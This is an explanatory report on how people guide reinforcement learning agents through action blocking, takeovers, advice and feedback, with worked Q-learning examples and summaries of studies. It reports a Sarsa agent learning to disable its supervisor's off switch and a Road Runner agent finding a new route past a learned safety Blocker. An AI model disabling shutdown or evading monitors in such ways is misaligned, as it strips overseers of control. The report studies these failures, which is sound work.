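# Human Advice to Reinforcement Learning Agents through Indirect and Language-Based Interfaces

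## Reinforcement learning and the kinds of human teaching

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by acting, receiving numerical rewards and adjusting its behaviour to collect more of them. The system, called the agent, may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that operates a computer. An agent on its own learns by trial and error, which is slow and sometimes dangerous, so researchers have long looked for ways to let a person help. The person might stop the agent from doing something, take over the controls, name a goal, explain a rule in words, or say whether the last move was good. In 1959 John McCarthy had already described an "Advice Taker", a program that could learn by being told, and *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces today's methods back to it.

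Most people who could give such help cannot look inside the agent, so they watch what it does and guess at the rest. An example small enough to work through by hand is the easiest way to see how much they miss.

### States, actions, rewards and values

*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes a learner that "is not told which actions to take" and has to find the good ones by trying them. At each step, the agent observes a state, which is the information it has about its situation, and picks an action. It then receives a reward (a single number) and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Everything outside the agent is its environment.

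Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot's state is its battery level, high or low. When the battery is high, the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. When it is low, the robot can also return to its dock and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the reward for that step is −3.

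Recharging earns nothing by itself, yet it is often the right thing to do, because a full battery makes later cans possible. The agent therefore needs an estimate of future reward as well as a record of past reward. The usual quantity is a discounted sum,

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a can that arrives on the third step is worth 0.81 of a can that arrives on the first. An estimate of this sum for each state is a value function. As Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, state values alone do not yield a policy: knowing that a full battery is worth a lot does not tell the robot how to get one. Many agents therefore keep a Q-value for each pair of state and action, an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking that action in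 that state.

Q-learning is a common way of improving these estimates. After each step the agent computes

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* is the action taken in it, *r* is the reward and *s′* is the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old one.

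Suppose the robot, with a low battery, goes searching and runs flat. The reward is −3, and after the rescue its battery is high. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and let the robot hold these estimates, invented for the purpose:

| Battery | Action | Q-value before | Q-value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| high | wait | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| low | search | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| low | wait | 1.0 | 1.0 |
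| low | recharge | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The best action on a high battery has a value of 4.0, so the step now seems to be worth −3 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 0.6. The robot's previous estimate was 2.0, and its new estimate is 2.0 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 2.0) = 1.3. Recharging is now its preferred action on a low battery.

### What a person watching can and cannot see

An office worker watching this saw a robot with a low battery set off, stop and get carried back to its dock. If the robot has a display, the worker may also have seen the reward of −3. The worker might naturally conclude that the robot has learned not to set off with a low battery.

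With a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5, though, the same accident would have left the estimate for searching at 1.86, still the highest of the three, and the robot would search again the next time its battery ran low. The worker saw nothing that would distinguish these two robots. Their later behaviour is only a partial clue, since most agents sometimes choose a random action to explore. A robot that searches on a low battery may therefore be trying an action it rates badly rather than the one it rates highest.

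Real agents are harder to interpret than this one. A large agent has a neural network in place of the table, and the network's weights would mean little to most advisers. Some agents have no value estimates, because policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly from the rewards. In the general scheme of *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021), the source of help may know nothing of the agent's algorithm, weights or settings and may have only a partial view of the environment. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) makes ignorance of the agent's workings a design rule. The human adviser can receive the history of states, actions and rewards, and the agent's proposed action, but the agent stays "a black box to the human".

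The person may also see things that the agent cannot. The worker sees a corridor full of cans, while the robot's state contains only a battery level. If the worker says "search, they're right there" when the battery is low, the robot can only associate that advice with a low battery, and the next day it may search an empty corridor when its battery is low.

### Advice, feedback, correction, demonstration

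Sutton and Barto advise using reward to convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Under this advice, a designer who knows that the robot ought to recharge early would not reward it for going to the dock. In their example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them and still lose the game. Knowledge of how to do a task must therefore be conveyed by other means, and people can do this in several ways.

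Researchers don't name the kinds of human teaching consistently. Najar and Chetouani found "advice" used for rules, constraints, action preferences, instructions, feedback and occasionally demonstrations. They define advice as any teaching signal that the teacher can communicate "without executing the task". This excludes demonstrations, in which the teacher performs the task and the agent learns from the resulting sequence of states and actions.

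Advice in this broad sense includes guidance, which suggests what to do next, and feedback, which concerns something the agent has already done. Guidance may narrow the options to a few or name a single one. Najar and Chetouani call the latter a contextual instruction. An instruction can be as small as "turn left", or it can be a command, such as "go to the dock", that leaves the individual movements to the agent. Evaluative feedback grades what the agent did, while corrective feedback names the action that would have been right. The agent has to associate a correction with the state it has just left, not the one it is in when the correction arrives.

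| Signal | Example with the can-collecting robot | What the agent still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| General advice | Before the first run: "If the battery is low, recharge." | Whether the rule is a good one |
| Contextual instruction | With the battery low: "Recharge now." | Where else the instruction holds |
| Correction | After a search on a low battery: "You should have recharged." | Which step the person meant, and where else the correction holds |
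| Evaluative feedback | After the same search: "Bad." | Which action would have been better |
| Demonstration | The person drives the robot to its dock by remote control | What about the situation made the person do so |

Najar and Chetouani's definition counts a shout of "bad!" as advice, because the person shouting has not performed the task. From here on, this report uses "advice" only for guidance on what to do, and treats evaluative feedback separately. A spoken correction still counts as advice because it names an action. The distinction matters because the two signals leave the agent with very different amounts of work. After "bad", the robot with a low battery still has to choose between two other actions, while "recharge" leaves it no choice to make. An agent with a hundred actions would still have 99 to choose from after "bad".

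Some of the wider literature follows the opposite convention. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses "feedback" as the umbrella term and sorts it by whether the person intends to evaluate, instruct or describe. A fourth category covers feedback given without any particular intent, such as a grimace at a robot's cleaning. The scheme puts both action advice and demonstrations under instruction, so it drops the distinction between them that Najar and Chetouani treat as basic.

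Unlike contextual advice, general advice states the conditions under which it applies, so the adviser can write it down before learning starts and then leave. Bignold and colleagues give an example from simulated robot football, in which a person gave the defending team two rules before training: move towards the ball if it is far away, and do something with it if it is near. The team did better than one without the rules. But someone has to foresee the situations in which a rule will apply, and Najar and Chetouani note that this takes knowledge of the task, the environment and the robot's sensors. For example, a robot cannot use a rule about a low battery if it cannot measure its charge.

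Contextual advice is much easier to produce. The person watches and says "recharge" when recharging looks sensible, and the agent has to infer the unstated condition from the current state. If the robot's state also included its location and the time of day, "recharge" might mean "whenever the battery is low", "whenever you are near the dock", or "whenever it is five o'clock". The person also has to be present and speak before the moment passes, which rules out many fast tasks. The two kinds of advice can overlap. For example, a person can comment on specific moments in recordings of earlier runs, or add a general rule halfway through training.

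### Four places where teaching can enter

Any signal has to change something in the learning process. Najar and Chetouani distinguish four places where it can do so, and the robot can illustrate all of them. Suppose the robot still has the estimates it had before the accident, and a person wants it to recharge when its battery is low.

- **The reward.** The system adds a number from the person, say 1, to whatever the environment pays for recharging, and the agent learns from the total. One known hazard is that an agent may go round in circles to collect the extra reward.
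- **The value function.** The system raises the estimate for recharging directly, for instance from 1.5 to 2.5. It thereby treats the person's signal as a judgement of the action's long-term worth.
- **The policy.** The system makes recharging more probable on a low battery, either by adjusting the policy itself or by combining it with a separate model of what the teacher wants (policy shaping, which raises the question of how far to trust the teacher).
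- **The single decision.** The robot recharges this once because the person said so, and the system alters none of its estimates. The robot then learns from what follows: recharging pays 0 and leads to a high battery, so the step is worth 0 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.6, and the ordinary Q-learning update moves the estimate from 1.5 to 2.55.

These routes differ in how much access they need. Editing a value function or a policy requires access to the agent's internals, and the agent must have that component. Rewards and executed actions pass between the agent and its environment, so a separate program, which Abel and colleagues call a protocol program, can change them without knowing anything about the learner. Overruling a single decision also suits an adviser who cannot see the agent's estimates, because the agent can learn from the reward that a suggestion was poor.

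### What makes an interface indirect

An indirect interface is a means of guidance in which an intermediary, such as a filter or a learned policy, comes between the adviser's choice and the action the agent executes. Four cases show where this definition is clear and where it needs refining.

**A joystick that overrides the agent** is a direct interface, because the person's movement of the stick is the action. Najar and Chetouani observe that steering a robot this way resembles giving it a continuous stream of instructions, except that the robot carries out every one, whereas a robot that is only told what to do may do something else. Such takeovers are common in current robot learning. For example, HIL-SERL, a training method that *BEE* (2026) describes, combines demonstrations with human takeovers in states where the robot tends to fail.

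Small changes to how a joystick works can determine whether it counts as a direct or indirect interface. In a 2004 system by Rosenstein and colleagues, which Najar and Chetouani describe, the robot executed a weighted average of its own action and its supervisor's. If the robot's action is to steer 10 degrees left and the supervisor steers 20 degrees right, equal weights make the robot steer 5 degrees right. The interface is indirect because the robot can execute an action that neither of them chose. *UniIntervene++* (2026) cites a method called RLIF, which treats the moment when a person intervenes as a negative reward, so taking over the controls also signals that the robot was behaving badly.

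**A button that blocks an action.** This is indirect, because the person decides only what will not happen and the agent's policy still selects what will. Abel and colleagues illustrate it with a grid of squares, some of them lava pits that cost 200 points. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the human withholds the move, and the agent receives a large penalty and finds itself on the same square as before. It gets no sign that a person was involved. (In their experiments a program written by someone who knew the task stood in for the human.)

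**A spoken subgoal** is also an indirect form of teaching, because the robot's own policy produces every movement. In *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a coach watches a robot through its cameras and picks the next step of a kitchen task from a list, such as turning on a burner, but "never outputs an action". *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) describes the same arrangement in terms of reinforcement learning. The adviser's actions are sentences, and its environment includes both the objects around the robot and the robot policy that turns those sentences into motion. An adviser of this kind has to learn how the policy responds to words. In both studies the adviser was a vision-language model, off-the-shelf in *CoachSI* and specially trained in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*.

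The subgoal case also shows that the definition is incomplete, because whether an interface is direct depends on what counts as an action. Sutton and Barto allow actions to be anything from motor voltages to the decision to have lunch. If the can-collecting robot's actions are "search", "wait" and "recharge", a person who presses a "recharge" key that overrides its choice has picked the action, and the interface is direct. The same key is an indirect interface if the agent controls wheel speeds, because a policy must then translate the command into those speeds. The designer therefore has to fix the agent's set of actions before anyone can classify the interface as direct or indirect.

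A "good" or "bad" button is better classed as a channel for evaluative feedback than as an indirect interface. "The adviser's choice" is better read as a choice about what the agent should do, and the person who presses the button has not chosen an action, ruled one out or set a goal. There is therefore no choice for a filter or a policy to carry out. A looser reading would make the button the most indirect interface of all, because the whole learning algorithm stands between it and the robot's next movement.

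People do not always follow that classification. Najar and Chetouani report, from experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal, that people who can communicate only through a grading button also use it to guide the agent's next action. For example, someone who sees the robot turn towards its dock may press "good" to encourage it to continue. The agent instead credits the action it has just finished, which may have been the search that drained its battery.

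## Changing what the agent's actions do

A protocol program operates on three channels between an agent and its environment, without needing access to the internals of either. The channels are the states the agent observes, the actions it sends and the rewards it receives. Abel and colleagues worked out what a human can do with each channel.

### Protocol programs

From the outside, an agent is a function that takes the latest state and reward and returns an action. A protocol program has the same inputs and output, so it can take the agent's place without any change to the environment. Internally, it can get a proposed action from the agent and a judgement from the human, in any order its designer chooses. The simplest protocol program passes everything between the agent and the environment unchanged, and another executes only the human's choices, but the useful ones draw on both the agent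 and the human.

State manipulation changes what the agent observes. An engineer might hide features that confuse a household robot, or add one that the robot cannot yet work out from its sensors. Abel and colleagues suggest that a person could supply such features live and stop once the agent has learned to generate them itself. Training in simulation is an extreme case, in which the program connects the agent to a simulator while the human watches, then switches to the real environment when the human says the agent is ready.

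In reward manipulation, the human's number replaces the environment's reward or adds to it. The old problem of agents that go round in circles to collect a bonus has a cure, and a protocol program can apply it. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proposed giving each state a potential φ(s), a rough score for how promising it is, and adding this to the reward for a step from *s* to *s′*:

$$F = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

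A step to a better state usually earns a bonus, and a step back brings a penalty. Over a long run, the discounted bonuses cancel. The first step contributes γφ(s₁), the second contributes −γφ(s₁), and so on, until only −φ(s₀) is left. The agent cannot change its starting state, so the bonus doesn't change which policy is best, though it can help the agent find that policy sooner.

Action pruning, the remaining single-channel method, blocks selected actions in selected states. Abel and colleagues focus mostly on this method, and their lava grid is the clearest introduction to it.

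### A blocked step into lava

The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal square, -200 for entering lava and 0 for entering any other square. Suppose it uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, and all its Q-value estimates are still 0.

1. The agent stands in column 3, row 4, and proposes to move down. The square below is safe, so the human lets the move through. The agent arrives in column 3, row 3, with a reward of 0.
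2. It now proposes to move right, into lava. The human refuses, and the program sends no action to the environment.
3. The program gives the agent column 3, row 3 as its new state and −200 as its reward.
4. The agent's estimate for moving right becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−200 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = −100. Its estimates for the other moves are still 0, so it prefers one of those.

A real fall would have produced the same update if it had ended the run. The agent gets no sign of the human, so its data are equally consistent with a penalty for hitting a wall.

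The penalty matters as much as the block. Suppose the program held the agent in place but gave it a reward of 0, and the best move from that square was worth 0.81. A blocked step into lava would then be worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, because the agent would lose only one turn. The agent would rank the lava just below its best move and keep trying it whenever it explored. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) saw a similar effect in *Look Before You Leap*. When they removed the penalty from a blocking scheme for a simulated puck, the agent's scores varied more and it never settled on the best policy.

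In a grid this small, the program can store every refused move along with the square it was refused in. The human can leave once the agent has tried each deadly move.

Blocking an action and letting the agent choose again works only if the environment pauses in the meantime. A moving car doesn't pause, so the blocker has to substitute a safe action for the refused one, and the designer has to decide which of the two the agent learns from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers modern methods related to pruning: action masks, which rule out options from a list, and shields, which reject or adjust unsafe actions just before execution. It recommends updating the agent's value estimates using the executed action, and not only the unsafe one that the policy proposed. In the lava grid, by contrast, the agent learns a false consequence for the action it chose.

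Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the choice can change what the agent learns about its supervisor. They proved that Q-learning, if it learns from executed actions and tries everything often enough, ends up with the policy it would have learned with no supervisor at all. It goes on proposing what the supervisor forbids. They also tested a version of Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the next action the agent really executes instead of the best one available. In a small grid where a supervisor could stop the agent, Sarsa learned to disable the off switch first, while Q-learning left the switch alone. In another grid a bottle of whisky made the agent's later actions erratic. There Q-learning's indifference was a fault: it drank the whisky, and Sarsa walked round it. (The supervisors were programs.)

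A designer who wants the agent to avoid blocked actions should make the block look like part of the environment, as the lava grid does. But when something valuable lies behind the block, which is true of some dangers but not of lava, the agent then has a reason to find a way around it.

### How accurate the human has to be

Someone has to decide which actions to block, and few people know the exact value of every action. Abel and colleagues therefore assume a human with approximate knowledge. Let *Q\**(*s*,*a*) be the true value of action *a* in state *s* if the agent acts perfectly afterwards, and let *Q*<sub>H</sub>(*s*,*a*) be the human's estimate. Assume that the two never differ by more than β. The program blocks any action that the human rates more than 2β below the best one:

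$$Q_H(s,a) < \max_{a'} Q_H(s,a') - 2\beta$$

This rule never blocks an optimal action. The human may underrate the optimal action *a\** by β and overrate a rival *a′* by β, but the rival's true value is no higher, so it cannot appear more than 2β ahead:

$$Q_H(s,a^*) \ge Q^*(s,a^*) - \beta \ge Q^*(s,a') - \beta \ge Q_H(s,a') - 2\beta$$

The rule also limits how bad a surviving action can be. A survivor's rating is at most 2β below the human's rating of *a\**, and each of those two ratings can be wrong by β:

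$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q_H(s,a) - \beta \ge Q_H(s,a^*) - 3\beta \ge Q^*(s,a^*) - 4\beta$$

No action that gets through is more than 4β below optimal.

Abel and colleagues state a stronger result, that the total value of the agent's policy is never more than 4β below the best possible. Their proof does not establish this, and it is false in general. The value *Q\** describes one poor choice followed by perfect behaviour, whereas a real agent can make a poor choice at every step. The losses then add up to

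$$4\beta + \gamma\,4\beta + \gamma^2\,4\beta + \dots = \frac{4\beta}{1-\gamma}$$

With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, that is 2 for each action and 20 in total.

A two-button machine can reach this limit. Button A gives a reward of 2, button B gives none, and neither changes the machine's state. With a discount factor of 0.9, always pressing A has a value of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, while pressing B once and A from then on has a value of 0.9 × 20 = 18. A human whose estimates are off by β = 0.5 might rate A at 19.5 and B at 18.5. The gap is then 1, exactly 2β, so B remains available to the agent. An agent that always presses B gets no reward and falls 20 short of the optimum, ten times the loss that the paper's statement allows.

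This is a worst case. Button A is still available, and an agent that keeps learning can discover it, but the guarantee doesn't cover the time before it does.

The result is more encouraging for preventing disasters than for speeding up learning. If a human's estimates in the lava grid are off by as much as β = 10, the rule is certain to block stepping into lava, because that is about 200 worse than any sensible move, far more than 4β = 40. But ordinary moves have true values between 0 and 1, so the rule is not guaranteed to distinguish a short route from a long one. To prune detours, the human would need estimates accurate to a small fraction of a point.

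### A program in the human's place

Abel and colleagues ran two experiments, one for each purpose, and a program did the blocking in both.

The test of preventing disasters used Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, with an added speed limit for the paddle and a large penalty for breaking it. The agent used an off-the-shelf algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization. The blocking program checked whether each action would exceed the limit. Over 16 trials, the agent with the blocker did much better early on. The unblocked agent had nearly caught up after 400,000 actions, but its total return over the whole period was about five times worse because of the penalties it received while learning. The odd transitions that blocking creates did no visible harm to learning.

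For the other test, an agent drove a taxi on a 10 × 10 grid, picked up one passenger and delivered them. The program blocked the drop-off action whenever the passenger was aboard and the taxi was not at the destination, and gave a reward of −0.01. The taxi can be on any of 100 squares and the passenger on any of 100 squares or in the taxi, for about 10,100 combinations. With the rule, only about 200 of these can occur before delivery, because the passenger can never get out in the wrong place. Q-learning collected substantially more reward with the rule. R-MAX, an algorithm that explores by treating untried actions as highly rewarding, gained even more and had effectively solved the task after a few episodes.

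These blockers knew exactly what to block, reacted at once and never got tired, so the experiments don't show whether people can do the blocking. They are good evidence that different learning algorithms can cope with it.

### Two researchers and three Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) applied blocking to agents learning Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner, with Saunders and Sastry as the human overseers. For the first four and a half hours, the overseer watched every frame and stopped any action that would cause a catastrophe, with the game slowed down so that a human could react. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate those decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

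Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so certain outcomes were defined as catastrophes for the experiments. In Pong, the agent had to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it had to avoid shooting its own barriers, and in Road Runner, it had to avoid losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still played well. In Road Runner, oversight cut the rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001, but the agent still died once every 10,000 frames.

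The study also suggests that an agent can still need blocking after it has learned to avoid catastrophes. Some agents received huge penalties for catastrophes but were no longer blocked after an initial period of human blocking, and they never completely stopped causing them. In Pong, even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. The attempts became much rarer when Saunders and colleagues switched learning off, which suggests that an agent avoiding a danger gradually forgets about it as training continues. A table of estimates like the one for the lava grid does not have this problem, but an agent that uses a neural network continues to need the Blocker.

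The blocked behaviour was also rewarding in Road Runner, where an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by moving on to the harder second one. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The corner looked different from the frames in the Blocker's training data, so the Blocker presumably did not recognise the danger. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

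Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the network, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A handful of human labeling mistakes had been causing thousands of deaths. The Pong Blocker was much more robust, and worked even on an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. But it only had to keep the agent out of a single strip of the screen, while the Road Runner Blocker had to prevent many kinds of death.

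Abel and colleagues had foreseen the difficulty. A classifier's test score predicts its performance only in situations like those in the test, and a learning agent keeps moving into new ones. One remedy is to call the human back when the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation. As Saunders and colleagues point out, the system that decides when to call must then never miss a new danger, which is not much easier than the original problem.

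Learned monitors still often intervene at the wrong time. *StepSafe* (2026) trains a monitor to stop an agent before it does irreversible harm. After training aimed at timing, the monitor's first intervention came exactly at the harmful step in 29.7% of unsafe runs. In 19.5%, it came two or more actions early, often in response to something unrelated to the harm.

### The price of a training set

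To estimate what blocking would cost elsewhere, Saunders and colleagues broke the human's time into three factors:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs per observation, *N* is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic example. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations, which gives about 4.4 hours.

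The factor that can grow very large is ρ. It was low in Pong because a new agent constantly moves towards the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ had risen to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would have taken 110 days. Building a blocker therefore takes longer for better-behaved agents, at least by this method. It also takes longer when the dangers lie deep inside a task. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms with ledges to fall from, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseers would have to watch for a year or more.

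The obvious response is to make danger more frequent while the human is there. Xu and colleagues did this in their simulated tasks by sometimes starting the agent next to an obstacle and by hiding the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent would not learn to stay away. The human only had to label contact with the obstacle, at about 0.1 seconds per label. Labeling took about three hours for a sliding puck and a jointed arm and about five for a four-legged walker. On real hardware, the human would have to catch every additional near miss.

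### Dangers that must be seen well ahead

In all three Atari games, the overseer could wait until the last moment to block the agent's action. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that could be prevented this way, which they call locally avoidable, so the overseers needed no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to block, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car, which can brake just before an obstacle at walking pace, but at speed the human has to recognise the danger much earlier.

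Xu and colleagues tested this on two versions of the puck task. In one, the puck can stop within a single step. In the other, its brakes are weaker, and stopping from full speed takes about 13 steps. They adapted the method of Saunders and colleagues to both versions. It worked with the strong brakes but failed with the weak ones because the Blocker intervened too late for the puck to stop.

Their own method adds a learned model of how the environment behaves. Before each action, it simulates the agent's policy in the model and applies the Blocker to the predicted states. If any of them looks catastrophic, a planner replaces the current action. This brought catastrophes close to zero in both puck tasks. The human still only labels the obstacle, because the model predicts which actions will lead to it. However, the simulation has to run far enough ahead, and the designer has to know roughly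 how far that is.

Another option is to help the person foresee the agent's mistakes. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, had a human supervise a simulated car while the screen showed its predicted path for the next second as a line of dots. The dots turned red if the path led to a crash, and the person could then take over with a gamepad. After 10,000 steps, the car completed 76% of test drives on its own. The best competing method reached 46% and needed the human at the controls for more of the training. The display does not account for all of the improvement, because the method also learns more from each takeover. When a program replaced the human, removing this additional learning cut the success rate from 81% to 42%. A one-second warning is useful in traffic, but it does not help with a mistake whose consequences appear hundreds of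 frames later.

### People supervising robots today

In much of the recent work on robots, the person takes over the controls instead of only blocking the agent's actions. Taking over vetoes the agent's action and replaces it with a correct one, or at least a better one. It also gives researchers a record of when people choose to step in, which does not look much like action pruning.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight participants supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, over 24 training runs. They then used a well-trained reference agent to estimate the value of each action. Relative to the best available action, the robot's actions were about as good when people intervened as when they did not, but people stepped in after the robot's prospects had stopped improving or begun to fall. Their corrections were often worse than the reference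 agent's actions. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, also found that operators act inconsistently in states that call for high precision, which bears on how far an agent should trust them.

The pruning rule assumes a human who compares the available actions in the current state. The finding comes from only eight people, in tasks where nothing terrible could happen, so it doesn't show that people would overlook lava. It does cast doubt on simulated overseers that react to single bad actions. When Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms using a simulated human who responds to stalled progress, the ranking exactly matched the one from real participants. The ranking from a simulated human who responds to single bad actions matched less closely.

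Human operators also seem to spend much of their effort helping robots that have stopped making progress. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a module to take over some of the human's interventions on a real robot arm, in tasks such as inserting a memory module and folding a towel. The module detects a sustained lack of progress and steers the robot back towards a state that previously led to success. Human operators controlled 34.3% of steps under HIL-SERL, the standard method, compared with 14.6% with the module and 24.6% with a rival system that predicts failures. Average success was highest with the progress module, at 88%, although each figure is based on only 20 test episodes per task.

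In *MILE* (2025), ten participants could take over a real robot whenever they wished. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) instead used a single trained operator, who did not know which learning method was running and stepped in only when failure was close but still avoidable.

| Study | Who intervened | Setting | Human effort |
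|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Two of the researchers | Atari games | Watched every frame for about 4.5 hours |
| *MILE* | Ten participants | Real robot | In control about 30–40% of the time |
| Cai and colleagues | Human driver | Simulated car | In control for 2,900 of 10,000 steps |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues | Eight participants | Simulated robot | In control for about 40,000 of 200,000 steps |
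| Deng and colleagues | Human operators | Real robot arm | In control for 34.3% of steps, or 14.6% with the module |
| *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* | One trained operator | Real mobile robot | In control for 15–20% of steps early on, 0–3% near the end |

The first row, from Saunders and colleagues, measures the time a person spent watching, while the other rows, from robot studies, measure the steps in which a person had the controls. An operator who intervenes in 2% of steps still has to watch the other 98%, so a low percentage can still mean a full day's work. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) calls this the human bottleneck, meaning that fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long training can go on. According to *Attune* (2026), a study of robot operators'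 attention, some workplaces let operators wait for an alert instead of watching continuously. But then the alert system has to detect everything that matters, which the Road Runner Blocker failed to do. In *UniIntervene++*, a learned module times the interventions, makes the corrections and returns control, but a human stays ready to take over for safety.

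## Advising without seeing the agent's value estimates

Ideally, a person advising the can-collecting robot would know how good each action is, how good the robot estimates it to be, what the robot is about to do, and what its goal is. Most people can judge roughly how good the actions are but don't know the robot's estimates.

Each gap in the adviser's knowledge causes a different problem. An adviser who misjudges the true values gives bad advice, although a rule for blocking actions can allow for errors of a known size. An adviser who cannot see the robot's estimates may give good advice that the robot doesn't need. Knowing the robot's next action would prevent this for one step, but the adviser still wouldn't know how close the decision was or whether the robot would make the same choice later. Not knowing the goal is the worst gap, because an action has no true value until the goal is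 specified.

### What hidden estimates cost

Suppose an adviser knows the task perfectly and can see everything except the robot's estimates. The table lists invented true values next to the estimates the robot held before its accident.

| Battery | Action | True value | Robot's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| high | wait | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| low | search | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| low | wait | 8.6 | 1.0 |
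| low | recharge | 9.0 | 1.5 |

The robot's value estimates are all far too low, but only their order affects what it does. It already prefers the right action when its battery is high, but it prefers the worst one when its battery is low.

The adviser can give advice only three times, and the battery stays high for the first three steps. An adviser who starts immediately uses all three turns telling the robot to search, which it would have done anyway. When the battery then runs low and the robot sets off to search, the adviser can no longer advise against it.

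An adviser who could see the estimates would wait until the battery was low and say "recharge" once. That would raise the estimate for recharging from 1.5 to 2.55, above the 2.0 for searching, so the robot would then recharge unprompted. The adviser would still have two pieces of advice left.

### Teaching on a budget

Torrey and Taylor (2013) studied this problem in *Teaching on a Budget*, using programs as both teacher and student. The teacher, a trained agent, had a budget that let it advise the student, a beginner, in only a fixed number of states. Torrey and Taylor hoped that such teachers would one day train human players, whose patience is limited. When the adviser is human, the budget can instead represent the adviser's effort.

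Their teachers measured the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The formula uses the teacher's Q-values. With the true values in the table, the importance is 10.0 − 9.5 = 0.5 when the battery is high and 9.0 − 6.7 = 2.3 when it is low, so a teacher with a threshold of 1 would advise only when the battery is low. The robot's estimates give the opposite ranking, 2.0 for the high battery and 1.0 for the low one. The formula comes from earlier work by Clouse, who applied it to the learner's estimates as a rough measure of the learner's confidence.

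Torrey and Taylor compared four rules for when a teacher should give advice. The teacher always recommends the action it would take itself, and none of the rules uses the student's Q-values.

| Rule | When the teacher advises | What the teacher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Early advising | In the first states the student meets, until the budget runs out | Nothing beyond its own policy |
| Importance advising | When *I*(*s*) reaches a threshold | Its own Q-values |
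| Mistake correcting | When *I*(*s*) reaches a threshold and the student announces a wrong action | Its own Q-values and the student's announcement |
| Predictive advising | When *I*(*s*) reaches a threshold and the teacher expects a wrong action | Its own Q-values and a model of the student's past behaviour |

For predictive advising, the teacher trained a classifier after each game on what the student had just done.

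The main test was Pac-Man, with students training for 1,000 games and a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Some students saw the maze through 16 simple features and could reach about 2,600 points. Others had 7 carefully designed features and could reach about 3,800. When teacher and student were of the same kind, correcting mistakes the student announced in important states worked better than advising in important states whether or not the student had announced a mistake, which worked better than advising early. For the stronger students, early advising was no better than no advice.

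Predicting the student's mistakes worked nearly as well as being told about them. With the weaker students, the teacher predicted the next action correctly 79% of the time, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of mistake correcting. But when a 7-feature teacher advised a 16-feature student, accuracy fell to 61% and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, accuracy was between 44% and 59%, compared with 33% for random guessing, and predictive advising lost its advantage. The classifier that predicts actions needs plenty of data, but older data become outdated as the student changes.

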